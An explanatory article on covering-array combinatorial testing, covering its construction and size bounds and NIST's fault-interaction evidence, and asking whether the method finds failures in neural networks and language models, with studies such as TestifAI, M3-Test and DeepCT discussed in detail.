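# Can covering-array combinatorial testing find failures in neural networks and language models?

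## What is a covering array, and why do software testers rely on it?

A covering array is a table of tests used in combinatorial testing, a method for testing systems whose behaviour depends on many conditions at once. The tester lists the input properties that might matter and chooses a few settings for each. The table then holds a small set of tests in which every combination of settings for any two properties appears at least once. Larger tables do the same for any three properties, or more. The idea came from the statistical design of experiments, where researchers used similar tables to compare crops and fertilisers. Software engineers have applied it to programs since the 1980s, and much of the later work comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). More recently, testers have used the method on image classifiers, driving systems and language models, which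 learn their behaviour from data.

### From a list of factors to a table of tests

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) illustrates the problem with a few lines of code that fail only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. A tester who tries low pressure with low volume, then high pressure with high volume, sees every setting work but misses the fault. Testing every combination would find it, but the number of combinations multiplies with each added property. Ten text effects in a word processor, each on or off, give 1,024 combinations, and 34 switches give about 17 billion.

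A *factor* is a property of the test input that the tester varies, and its *values* are the finitely many settings it can take in the test. For a quantity with many possible values, such as pressure, the tester divides the range into a few bands and picks one value from each, assuming that the program handles all values in a band the same way. A test assigns one value to every factor. A *t-way combination* assigns one value to each of t factors. For example, "pressure below 10, volume above 300" is a 2-way combination, or pair. A *covering array of strength t* is a table of tests, one per row, in which every allowed t-way combination appears at least once.

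The smallest useful example has three factors, A, B and C, each with the values 0 and 1. They have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations in all. There are three ways to pick two of the factors and four ways to set any two, which makes 12 pairs, and four tests contain every one of them:

| Test (A, B, C) | A with B | A with C | B with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 011 | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| 101 | 10 | 11 | 01 |
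| 110 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Each of the last three columns shows all four settings. A test contains three pairs, so four tests have room for exactly 12, and this array fills the room without a single repeat. A table in which every combination appears equally often is an orthogonal array, the older design from which covering arrays descend. Orthogonal arrays do not exist for every set of factors, and they can be large. Grömping (2024), in *Implementing arrays for fault detection in R software*, gives a case with six factors of 2, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 values. All combinations come to 3,360 tests and an orthogonal array takes 1,680. A covering array, where each pair has to appear only once or more, takes 56. (A tester can also demand more appearances. The required minimum is the *index* of the array, and in an ordinary covering array it is 1.)

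### Why the arrays stay small

That case needs at least 56 tests, because the factors with 7 and 8 values form 56 pairs of values, and each test can cover only one of them. Grömping points out that 56 tests still suffice if the number of two-valued factors rises from two to 600.

The general arithmetic runs as follows. Take k factors with v values each, and write C(k, t) for the number of ways to choose t of them. There are C(k, t) · v^t different t-way combinations, and each test contains C(k, t) of them, so no array can have fewer than v^t rows. Overlaps push the real number higher, but not by much. A row that someone fills in at random contains any given t-way combination with probability 1/v^t. After N such rows the expected number of combinations still missing is

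C(k, t) · v^t · (1 − 1/v^t)^N,

and once this drops below one, at least one choice of N rows must miss nothing. Since each further row shrinks the remainder by the same proportion, the necessary N is about v^t times the logarithm of C(k, t) · v^t. For fixed t and v, that logarithm grows in step with log k. Hence the rule of thumb that Kuhn and colleagues give: the number of tests is proportional to v^t · log k.

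When every factor has two values, N tests can cover all pairs for at most C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) factors, where the brackets mean rounding up. Four tests can therefore handle three factors, as in the table above, six can handle 10, ten can handle 126 and twelve can handle 462. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) restate this result in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*.

So extra factors are cheap. Strength is not, because t sits in the exponent. Kuhn (2016), in *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*, works through nine configuration settings of an Android phone, with three to five values each and 172,800 possible configurations:

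| Strength | Tests | Share of all configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 137 | 0.08% |
| 4 | 625 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 2,532 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 9,168 | 5.3% |

Each one-step increase in strength multiplies the number of tests by roughly four, about the number of values per factor. Factors with more values require more tests for the same reason. With 20 factors of ten values each, one generator covers all pairs in 180 tests, while covering all 4-way combinations would take something like 20,000. A tester who can run only a fixed number of tests must therefore choose between higher strength and more values per factor, but can still include many factors.

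### How a generator builds one

Finding the smallest array is hard in general. Lei (2005), in *In-Parameter-Order*, notes that the problem is NP-complete even for pairs, which in practice means that nobody has a method that is fast in every case. Generators settle for arrays that are small. A well-known one is IPOG, the algorithm in NIST's free tool ACTS, which covers strengths from 2 to 6. As Lei, Kacker and colleagues describe it in *IPOG*, it adds one factor at a time:

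1. Take the first t factors and write down every combination of their values.
2. Add the next factor as a new column. Going down the rows, give each row the value that brings in the most t-way combinations not yet present.
3. If some combinations are still missing, fit them into places that earlier steps left open, or add new rows for them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every factor has a column.

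In a small example from Lei, factors A and B have the values 1 and 2, and C has 1, 2 and 3. The first step gives the rows 11, 12, 21 and 22. Adding C turns them into 111, 122, 213 and 221. Four pairs are still missing: A = 2 with C = 2, B = 1 with C = 2, A = 1 with C = 3, and B = 2 with C = 3. Two more rows, 212 and 123, cover all four. Six rows is the minimum here, since B and C alone have six pairs. The greedy choices can also produce more rows than the lower bound. In a 3-way example with three two-valued factors and one three-valued factor, Lei and colleagues start from 8 rows and finish with 14, two more than the lower bound from the v^t argument.

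Some combinations of values cannot occur in real inputs, such as text that is both subscript and superscript. A *constraint* is a rule that excludes such combinations. A test is valid if it satisfies every constraint, and the array needs to cover only the combinations that can occur in a valid test. Deleting the invalid rows from a finished array does not work, because each row also contains other combinations. Suppose A = 1 and B = 1 cannot occur together in the three-factor example. Row 110 must be deleted, but it is the only row with A = 1 and C = 0, and the only row with B = 1 and C = 0. No valid row contains both of these pairs, so the tester must add two rows, 100 and 010. The array grows from four rows to five, although the number of valid tests has fallen from eight to six.

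Generators such as ACTS therefore take the constraints as part of their input. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give a typical example with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks, two databases, and one rule that forbids a particular combination of operating system, browser and network. The rule removes 2 of the 36 combinations, and nine tests cover every pair that remains. Serra and colleagues point out that even for two-valued factors, where the formula above gives the minimum number of tests without constraints, finding the minimum becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden.

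A covering array supplies only the test inputs. The tester also needs an *oracle*, a rule that decides whether the output of each test is right or wrong. The simplest oracle checks only for crashes. Programmers can also write assertions into the code, for example that the new balance equals the old balance minus the withdrawal, so that a violation shows up as the program runs. Kuhn and colleagues cite work on smart cards in which combinatorial tests with such assertions found 80% to 90% of the errors. With much more effort, engineers can build a mathematical model of the system and use it to compute the correct output for every test.

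### How many conditions does a real failure need?

Everything about array size is arithmetic. Whether strength 2, 3 or 4 is enough is an empirical matter, and nobody had looked beyond pairs when NIST took it up in 1999. Its researchers read through records of faults and counted, for each one, the conditions that had to hold before the fault showed itself. Kuhn and colleagues put the results side by side. Each figure is the cumulative share of faults that needed at most that many conditions:

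| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The data in the medical column originally come from *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (Wallace and Kuhn, 2001), which covers software failures that caused no death or injury but led manufacturers to recall their products. The browser and server data come from *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002), which covers 194 critical bug reports on Mozilla, all verified and fixed, and 171 reports on the Apache web server. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*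 (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) added 329 error reports from the development of a large scientific data system at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center.

NIST draws what it calls the interaction rule from these counts: single factors and pairs trigger most failures, and interactions of three or more factors trigger progressively fewer. Later collections fit the rule. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023) shows ten sets of faults, including two from the MySQL database, and none contains a failure that needed more than six factors. Testing all pairs would have left between 3% and 38% of the recorded faults in the table uncovered, depending on the system, and testing all triples would have left between 1% and 13%. NIST therefore recommends strengths of 4 to 6 for critical software.

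The numbers may be so low because of the way people write programs. A fault inside a branch of the code can cause a failure only when the conditions for entering that branch hold, and most branches have few conditions. Kuhn and colleagues report that, of 7,685 "if" and "while" expressions in avionics software, 74% involved a single variable, 94% at most two and 98% at most three, although one involved 19. In *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, Kacker and Kuhn built a model that starts from this distribution, assumes that testing removes the simpler faults first, and comes close to the recorded curves. If this explanation is right, it gives no direct reason to expect similarly low numbers for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights rather than branches that a programmer wrote.

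The NIST researchers give most of the reasons to treat these counts with caution. The counts include only bugs that someone noticed and reported. Kuhn and Reilly concede that the reports don't show how thoroughly the software had been tested, so the reported bugs may be the ones that were easy to find. A fault that needs eight particular conditions could go unreported in the same program for years. Server reports often listed a whole configuration when perhaps only one or two settings mattered, which inflates the number of conditions. Browser reports sometimes named one function that set several conditions the report didn't list, which lowers the number. Of the 342 medical recalls, only 109 contained enough detail to classify.

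The share of faults triggered by a single condition also shows no clear pattern by maturity. Long use should remove the simple faults, but that share was 17% in the network security software and 66% in the medical devices, both already in use. All these systems are conventional programs, in which the same input under the same conditions should produce the same output. The figures are good evidence that failures of such programs tend to need few conditions, but they don't prove that no failure needs more than six.

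A sharper check is possible where every combination has already been tested. NIST had 36,626 tests for the Document Object Model, a web standard for working with the objects in a browser, and they covered every combination of the chosen values. Kuhn reports how many failures smaller arrays would have caught. The 702 tests covering all pairs (strength 2) and the 1,342 covering all triples (strength 3) each produced 27 failures. The 1,818 tests at strength 4 produced 72, and strengths 5 and 6 found no more. The strength-4 array therefore found every failure that the exhaustive set had found, with under 5% of the tests, which strongly supports the method. But a tester who stopped at strength 3 because it found no more failures than strength 2 would have missed 45 of the 72.

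Kuhn also describes an industrial trial. A company spent two months testing four packages of a subway control system, and its 438 tests exposed 7 bugs. Graduate students at the University of Texas at Dallas then spent two weeks testing the same packages with 296 combinatorial tests, which exposed 22 bugs but missed one of the company's 7. The company had designed its tests by conventional means, so the trial doesn't show whether 296 random tests would have done as well as the combinatorial ones.

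### Measuring coverage, and what full coverage guarantees

The same counting works for a set of tests that nobody designed as a covering array. Its *t-way coverage* is

t-way coverage = (allowed t-way combinations that appear in at least one test) ÷ (all allowed t-way combinations).

With k factors of v values and no constraints, the denominator of t-way coverage is C(k, t) · v^t. Kuhn and colleagues give an example with four two-valued factors a, b, c and d and the tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. There are C(4, 2) · 2² = 24 possible pairs of values. The tests miss five of them, namely a = 1 with b = 1, a = 1 with c = 1, a = 1 with d = 0, and the two pairs in which b and c differ. The 2-way coverage is therefore 19/24, or 79%, and the tester can write extra tests for the five missing pairs.

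Kuhn and colleagues also use a stricter measure, the share of factor sets for which every combination of values appears in the tests. The same four tests score 33% on this measure, because only two of the six pairs of factors qualify. Coverage also depends on t, the number of factors in each set. The array 000, 011, 101, 110 covers 100% of pairs and 50% of triples, because it contains four of the eight possible triples. The last few per cent of coverage take disproportionately many tests. For 30 two-valued factors, Kuhn gives 18 tests for about 95% of the triples and 33 for all of them.

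A covering array of strength t contains every allowed combination of t values in at least one row. If one of those combinations always causes a failure, whatever the other factors are set to, at least one test is guaranteed to fail, and the tester will see it if the oracle recognises the failure. The same holds for combinations of fewer than t values, since each is part of some allowed t-way combination. In the three-factor example, if B = 1 with C = 1 always crashes the program, test 011 crashes. The tester needs further tests to find out which pair caused the crash, because A = 0 with B = 1 and A = 0 with C = 1 also appear only in that test. If all four tests pass, no single value and no pair always causes a failure that the oracle can recognise.

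NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing at strengths 4 to 6 as "effectively exhaustive" on this basis, though it notes that nothing guarantees finding every defect. The array's guarantee covers only combinations of the factors and values on the tester's list, not the order in which events happen. (A separate design, the *sequence covering array*, includes every possible relative order of any t events; for six events and t = 3, ten of the 720 orderings are enough.) The four tests miss a fault that needs A, B and C all equal to 1, because 111 is not among them. The guarantee also requires that the combination cause the failure every time. If it does so only some of the time, as can happen with a language model that samples its answers, the one row that contains it may pass.

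## Do learned models fail because of a few interacting factors?

In an ordinary program, a combination such as low pressure with high volume can trigger a faulty branch and cause a failure every time. A trained image classifier has no such branch. Blur and low light together might make it mislabel 10% of the photographs it otherwise labels correctly, so a single test of that combination would probably pass.

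The same combination of values can produce different outcomes for two reasons. One is the *base input*, the photograph, question or prompt to which the tester applies the values. A photograph has many properties that aren't on the tester's list, such as the shape of an object or the colour behind it, and they affect whether blur and low light cause a failure. An image classifier normally gives the same altered photograph the same label each time, so a failure rate of 10% means that the combination always causes a failure on 10% of the photographs and never on the rest.

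The other reason is that a language model often picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

### How often must a combination appear?

Suppose m tests contain a certain combination, and each fails independently with probability p. All of them pass with probability (1 − p)^m, so at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m.

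| Failure rate p | Chance with 1 appearance | Chance with 10 appearances | Appearances for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 4 |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | 11 |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 22 |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 45 |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 230 |

For small p, the last column is roughly 2.3/p. An ordinary covering array guarantees that each combination appears at least once, which is enough only when p is close to 1.

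Many combinations appear more often than the guaranteed minimum. If every factor has three values, a strength-4 array contains each pair in at least nine tests, because the pair appears with all nine settings of any two other factors. For p = 10%, nine appearances give a 61% chance of at least one failure. A tester can also directly raise the index, which is the minimum number of times each combination must appear. Calbert and Dougherty (2022), in *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index*, recommend this for nondeterministic systems, where the same test can have different outcomes.

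The simplest way to reach index 10 is to repeat an ordinary array ten times. Calbert and Dougherty prove that much smaller arrays exist when there are many factors. For a fixed strength and number of values, the minimum number of rows grows roughly in proportion to the sum of log k and the index, where k is the number of factors. In their example, with 2,000 factors, seven values each and strength 6, index 1 needs at most 5,964,087 rows and index 10 at most 9,073,425. The bound for ten guaranteed appearances is therefore about 1.5 times the bound for one. Any six factors have 7^6 = 117,649 settings, so the average combination already appears about 51 times in an array of the smaller size, and the extra rows are needed only for the few combinations that appear rarely.

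Small designs can't repeat every combination many times. If each factor has v values, guaranteeing that every combination of values for any t factors appears n times takes at least n × v^t tests. For 20 factors with ten values each, the pairwise array of 180 tests contains each pair of values 1.8 times on average. Guaranteeing 22 appearances would take at least 2,200 tests.

A tester also can't conclude from one failure that the combination caused it, because learned models make mistakes on unaltered inputs too. The tester has to compare failure rates with and without the combination. Distinguishing a 20% rate from a 10% rate takes about 200 tests in each condition, for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

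### Repeated runs or different inputs?

Running one photograph through a deterministic classifier 22 times gives 22 identical results. Suppose a combination always causes a failure on 10% of photographs and never on the rest. Then 22 runs on one randomly chosen photograph have a 10% chance of exposing the failure, while one run on each of 22 randomly chosen photographs has the 90% chance shown in the table.

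Let q be the failure probability on a particular base input, so that p is the average of q over all inputs. If a tester picks one input at random and runs it m times, the chance that every run passes is the average of (1 − q)^m. This is never smaller than (1 − p)^m, the chance that every run passes when each uses a different random input. Repeating one input is therefore never more likely to expose a failure than running the same number of different inputs, and it is equally likely only if q is the same for every input. Suppose that 20% of questions fail half the time and the others never fail. Then p is again 10%, but 22 runs on one random question have only a 20% chance of exposing the failure, because 80% of questions never fail.

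Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how much each source of variation contributes in models that answer questions about pictures. For each of 1,500 questions, they prepared 20 damaged versions of the picture (five kinds of damage, such as blur, at four strengths) and 20 versions of the question with typing errors or similar changes. Pairing every picture version with every question version gives 400 joint tests per question. For two Qwen models, they took the questions that the model had answered correctly in unaltered form and under all 40 single changes, and repeated every joint test that had failed. About 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of a matched set of passing tests failed when repeated.

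Most of the variation in this experiment therefore came from the inputs. But the models always chose the most probable next word, and a model that samples its words can vary more between runs.

The failures also clustered on particular questions. For Qwen2.5-VL, 22% of the selected questions failed at least two joint tests. Wan and Wang calculate that under 5% would have done so if every question had the same failure rate. A higher index helps with this clustering only if each row uses a different base input. Alternatively, the tester can run the whole array on many inputs, which multiplies the number of tests but shows how the same changes affect the results for each input.

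### Can pairs predict what three or four changes do?

NIST's fault counts gave software testers a reason to stop at low strengths. For learned models, some of the closest evidence comes from *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026), which examines whether tests with one or two changes predict the results of tests with more. Each kind of change, called a *perturbation*, has six severity levels, from 0 (off) to 5. In combinatorial testing terms, each perturbation is a factor and its levels are the values. A test sets the level of every perturbation and applies that combination to a whole set of images or texts. Its result is the share that the model still classifies correctly.

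Three perturbations with six levels each make 216 settings:

- 1 with everything off
- 15 with one perturbation on
- 75 with two on
- 125 with all three on

If the perturbations act independently, the accuracy under a combination of them is the product of the accuracies under each one. In the worked example, accuracy is 0.9 under one perturbation, 0.8 under another and 0.7 under a third. The predicted accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under the first two together and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under all three.

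A chi-square test checks the independence assumption. For each setting, the tester squares the gap between measured and predicted accuracy and divides the result by r(1 − r)/N, where r is the predicted accuracy and N is the number of inputs. The tester then adds these values over all settings. If the sum is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the perturbations are not independent. With 10,000 images and a predicted accuracy of 0.72, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.45 percentage points, so a gap of two points would be strong evidence of an interaction.

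When all three pairs pass this check, Arif and colleagues consider it likely that the three perturbations are independent as a group. This assumption can fail. In the four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 of the earlier covering array, each factor equals 1 in half the tests, and any two factors both equal 1 in a quarter of them, as they would if they were independent. If the three factors were independent as a group, all three would equal 1 in an eighth of the tests, but 111 never appears.

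TestifAI, the tool that Arif and colleagues built, doesn't need independence. It trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions it averages, on the results with at most two perturbations switched on. The forest then predicts accuracy for the remaining settings. Arif and colleagues tried this on five classification tasks:

| Task | Model | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Perturbations |
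|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | 98.4% | brightness, zoom, motion blur, shear |
| Small photographs of objects | WideResNet | 94.7% | noise, brightness, JPEG compression, contrast |
| Objects in street scenes | YOLOv11 | 82.2% | shift, scale, contrast, brightness |
| Traffic signs | CNN-SE | 97.6% | darkening, video errors, blur, overexposure |
| Whether two questions mean the same | RoBERTa | 91.2% | synonyms, typos, contractions, punctuation |

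To check the predictions, they also ran every setting on every input. They report an overall error below 7% for settings with three and four perturbations. With three perturbations, more than 90% of the individual predictions were within 0.1 of the measured accuracy, but this includes the settings the forest was trained on. A harder check used only the 27 settings with all three perturbations at level 3 or above, none of which the forest had seen. For these settings, the predicted average accuracy was off by at most 0.109 on any task.

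Skipping the 125 settings that combine three perturbations cut model runs by 58%. TestifAI also stops running a setting once its accuracy estimate settles, which increased the reduction to between 62% and 83% on the four image tasks.

Arif and colleagues also made a comparison that bears more directly on interaction order. They trained forests on equal numbers of settings, either taking those with the fewest perturbations first or choosing at random from all settings. Taking the fewest first gave smaller errors on the settings left out of training. With four perturbations, settings that use at most two of them make up 171 of the 1,296, but training on these gave an average error comparable to that for three perturbations.

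These results are good evidence that average accuracy can largely be predicted from single perturbations and pairs, at least for common kinds of damage to images and text. Two features of the method weaken this evidence slightly. Arif and colleagues chose the forest's configuration by its error on three-perturbation results, so its predictions depend partly on higher-order information. The forest also can't predict an accuracy lower than the lowest in its training data, so it will overestimate accuracy wherever three perturbations do more damage than any single perturbation or pair in that data. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that TestifAI may be inaccurate for models with higher-order effects that pairs don't reveal, and they suggest adding some tests with three perturbations.

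TestifAI's tests are not a covering array either. They try each pair with everything else switched off, whereas every row of a covering array sets all the factors. A pairwise array for three six-level factors needs fewer tests, only 36 rows, but at least 20 of them apply all three perturbations at once, so it tests few pairs on their own.

### What average accuracy leaves out

A prediction of 70% accuracy doesn't identify which inputs will fail. It can also miss rare failures. If three perturbations together cause a new failure on one image in 200, accuracy falls by half a percentage point, far less than TestifAI's typical error.

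Wan and Wang's figures show how far the average and the individual case can diverge. If the harm from a damaged picture and the harm from an altered question simply added up, the average accuracy loss in the joint tests would be twice the average loss under single changes. The fourth column below makes that calculation:

| Model | Unaltered | Average under single changes | Joint, if losses add | Joint, measured |
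|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.33% | 40.00% | 38.67% | 38.58% |
| LLaVA | 69.13% | 67.90% | 66.67% | 66.63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.47% | 69.38% | 67.29% | 67.28% |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.60% | 74.28% | 72.96% | 72.96% |

The prediction is within 0.1 percentage points for all four models, so the two kinds of change hardly interact on average. They can still interact on individual questions. Of the questions that the Qwen models answered correctly under every change applied alone, more than a quarter failed at least one test that combined both kinds of change. For example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the picture was slightly blurred and when the question contained a few wrong characters, but it answered "Brown" when both changes were made.

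Average accuracy can also suggest an interaction that isn't there. Suppose a model gets 90% of images right under blur alone and 80% under low contrast alone. If every image that fails under blur also fails under low contrast, and the two together cause no new failures, joint accuracy is 80% rather than the 72% expected from multiplying the two rates. The independence test would indicate an interaction, although no image needed both changes to fail.

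The number of interacting factors also depends on how the tester defines them. In Wan and Wang's experiment, a tester could treat the damaged picture and the altered question as two factors with 20 values each. The "Brown" answer is then a failure of one pair, and covering all pairs takes 400 tests. Wan and Wang also split the same changes into four factors: the kind and strength of the picture damage, and the kind and strength of the text change. A pairwise array then needs only 25 tests, but the same failure now requires a 4-way combination that those tests may well miss.

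### Four parameters in emergency braking

The main evidence for higher-order interactions comes from driving. In *Analysing Experimental Results Obtained when Applying Search-based Testing to Verify Automated Driving Functions*, Kluck, Wotawa and colleagues (2021) tested two automatic emergency braking systems with search-based testing, which chooses new scenarios by how close earlier ones came to a crash. They examined how many scenario parameters must take particular values to produce a crash, and found that at least four must interact to give "critical scenarios of a high probability".

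The words "high probability" matter because a low failure rate alone doesn't show whether a pair of values is a weak cause or part of a larger combination that always fails. Suppose that four particular values always cause a crash together, and that each of the four factors has four equally likely values. A tester who looks at only two of these factors sees a crash in one of every 16 tests that contain the pair, or about 6%. If the other two conditions are on the list of factors, a higher-strength covering array will test all four together. If they are unlisted properties of the base input, the tester needs more base inputs.

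In a later study from largely the same group, *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a pairwise array of 978 simulated scenarios on two braking systems and recorded 36 crashes with one and 77 with the other. These results do not necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because a crash in a pairwise array can have more than two causes, and this array happened to contain 13% of all 4-way combinations. Klück and colleagues write that the strength that driving functions require "remains an open question".

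It is also doubtful whether the four-parameter finding is about learned behaviour. *Testing Autonomous and Automated Driving Functions* (Wotawa, 2022) describes an earlier braking system from the group's experiments. The system finds the car ahead with a simulated radar and an object detection algorithm, calculates the minimum braking distance, adds a safety margin that depends on speed, and brakes when the gap is no larger than the total. Klück and colleagues likewise describe an object detection module and a brake control function, and don't mention a neural network. The physics of driving may explain the number just as well, because whether one car hits another depends on the speeds of both cars, the distance between them and how far their paths overlap, whatever software controls the brakes.

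### How little anyone has measured

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) provide less direct evidence in *TESTNAV*. They ran all 1,296 settings of four perturbations on an image classifier, a model that detects paraphrases and a model that writes code. They looked for the best trade-offs between a large loss of performance and a small change to the input. A setting qualified if no other did at least as well on both counts and better on one. The qualifying settings had between one and four perturbations switched on, so testing perturbations one at a time would have missed some of them. This doesn't show that all four were necessary for any particular failure, since three of them might have done nearly the same damage.

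To count directly how many factors each failure needs, a tester would examine failures one at a time, as the NIST researchers did with bug reports. If an input fails with four perturbations on, the tester would run all 16 on/off combinations and note the smallest number of perturbations that still causes a failure. Repeating this for thousands of a learned model's failing inputs would give a table like NIST's.

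None of these studies provides such a count. Wan and Wang come closest because they check each joint failure against the matching single changes, but they never combine more than one change to the picture with one to the question. TestifAI and TESTNAV combine up to four perturbations but report averages over whole sets of inputs. The evidence on interaction order in learned models comes from a handful of studies, most of them on image or text models with at most four perturbations. The TestifAI runs include every combination of four perturbations on as many as 12,630 images per task, so they could supply the count if the result for each image were available.

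## Does covering combinations of neuron activations reveal more errors?

The factors so far have been properties of the input, such as blur or vehicle speed. A tester with access to a neural network's internals can also count combinations of neuron activations.

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its *code coverage*, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests run, because tests can't expose a fault in a line they never run. This measure is of very little use for a neural network. The network consists of layers of *neurons*, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Nearly every image goes through the same steps, with only the numbers differing between a right answer and a wrong one, so one photograph can run almost all the code.

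In 2017 Pei and colleagues proposed *neuron coverage* instead, in a tool called DeepXplore. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, describe the analogy behind it: neurons take the place of program statements. The formula is

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test) ÷ (all neurons).

The coverage score depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured eight networks on unaltered images, with each layer's outputs scaled to run from 0 to 1. Average coverage was 86% at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75. With a low threshold, a few images are enough for a high score. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues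 in which 25 random images of handwritten digits activated close to 100% of a classifier's neurons.

### Neurons as on/off factors

Neuron coverage considers each neuron separately. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed covering combinations of neurons within a layer. *DeepCT* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues), the 2019 version of the work, argues that neurons in the same layer are not connected to one another but together determine what the next layer does.

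Each neuron becomes a factor with two values: on (1) if its output is above zero, and off (0) otherwise. For a layer of n neurons, Ma and colleagues define three measures:

- **Sparse coverage** = (sets of t neurons that show all 2^t on/off combinations) ÷ C(n, t)
- **Dense coverage** = (on/off combinations of t neurons that occur) ÷ (2^t · C(n, t))
- **(p, t)-completeness** = (sets of t neurons that show at least a share p of their 2^t combinations) ÷ C(n, t)

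Dense coverage is ordinary t-way coverage with no combinations excluded. Sparse coverage is the stricter measure that Kuhn and colleagues use for software. In the paper's example, four inputs put a layer of four neurons into the states 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111. Four of the six pairs of neurons show all four combinations, so sparse coverage is 67%. The other two pairs, neurons 1 and 3 and neurons 2 and 4, show only two combinations each because their neurons are always in the same state. Dense coverage is 83%, since the pairs show 20 of the 24 possible combinations. The (0.5, 2)-completeness is 100% because every pair shows at least half of its combinations.

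The coverage denominators include combinations that no input can produce. For example, if one neuron's weighted sum is always the negative of another's, the two can never both be on, so full coverage is impossible.

There is also a practical difference from the arrays described earlier. A tester can set blur to level 3, but can't simply switch a neuron on. Someone has to find an image that has this effect. DeepCT, the tool that Ma and colleagues built, does so as follows:

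1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly, called the seed.
2. For the first hidden layer (a layer between input and output), list the on/off combinations that no test has produced yet.
3. Pick one at random and look for the smallest change to the seed that produces it.
4. Run the network on the new image, cross off every combination that it produces, and record whether the label has changed.
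5. Continue until the list is empty or time runs out. Then move on to the next layer, and later to the next seed.

Step 3 uses a constraint solver. The networks in the experiment have ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). As long as no neuron switches between on and off, every value the network computes is a linear function of the pixels. The condition "neuron 5 on, neuron 9 off" then becomes a pair of linear inequalities, and standard linear programming software can find the image that satisfies them while keeping the largest change to any pixel as small as possible.

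### What DeepCT found

Ma and colleagues tested two small networks that recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. One had three hidden layers with 64, 32 and 64 neurons, and the other had five with 84, 42, 64, 42 and 84. Both classified about 97.5% of the test images correctly. A network failed a test if its label for an image changed when no pixel had changed by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tests therefore covered only small artificial changes to existing images, known as adversarial perturbations, and not new natural images.

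The baseline was random testing. For each of 1,000 correctly classified digits, Ma and colleagues generated 10,000 copies with random changes of up to 0.15 per pixel. This exposed failures on 194 digits in the first network and 178 in the second, or 266 different digits in all. They then set these 266 aside, drew 50 of the remaining 734 and ran DeepCT on them with t = 2. The table gives averages per digit, and the DeepCT rows are cumulative:

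| Network and method | Tests | Sparse coverage | Dense coverage | Tests that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, random | 10,000 | 2.3% | 35.0% | 0% |
| First, DeepCT to layer 1 | 4,073 | 60.3% | 81.6% | 0.3% |
| First, DeepCT to layer 2 | 6,768 | 76.9% | 92.0% | 2.2% |
| First, DeepCT to layer 3 | 8,032 | 93.6% | 98.2% | 9.9% |
| Second, random | 10,000 | 1.2% | 32.6% | 0% |
| Second, DeepCT to layer 5 | 13,351 | 97.8% | 99.2% | 10.0% |

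DeepCT found failures on all 50 digits in both networks. Random testing scored 0% because the 50 digits were chosen from those on which it had already found no failures. Ma and colleagues explain that they left out fragile digits because these would have inflated DeepCT's failure rate. That is a fair reason, but it means the table can't show how the two methods compare on digits in general. It does show that DeepCT can find failures that 10,000 random changes miss.

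A solver that makes coordinated changes to pixels has a large advantage over random testing whatever its target is, so covering neuron pairs may not be why it found more errors. Random changes to 784 pixels largely cancel out. If a neuron gave every pixel the same weight, shifting all the pixels by 0.15 in the same direction would move its sum about 50 times as far as a typical random change. The coverage figures fit this explanation. Any single image puts each pair of neurons into one of its four combinations, so dense coverage can't fall below 25%, and random testing reached only 35% and 33% in the two networks. In the first network, 66% of the pairs stayed in the same combination through all 10,000 random tests.

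Separating the two effects would require running the same solver with single neurons as targets, or comparing DeepCT with an ordinary adversarial attack, which changes pixels specifically to get a wrong label. Ma and colleagues did neither. They also tried only t = 2 and left the effect of t to future work, so their results don't show how many neurons need to interact for a failure to occur.

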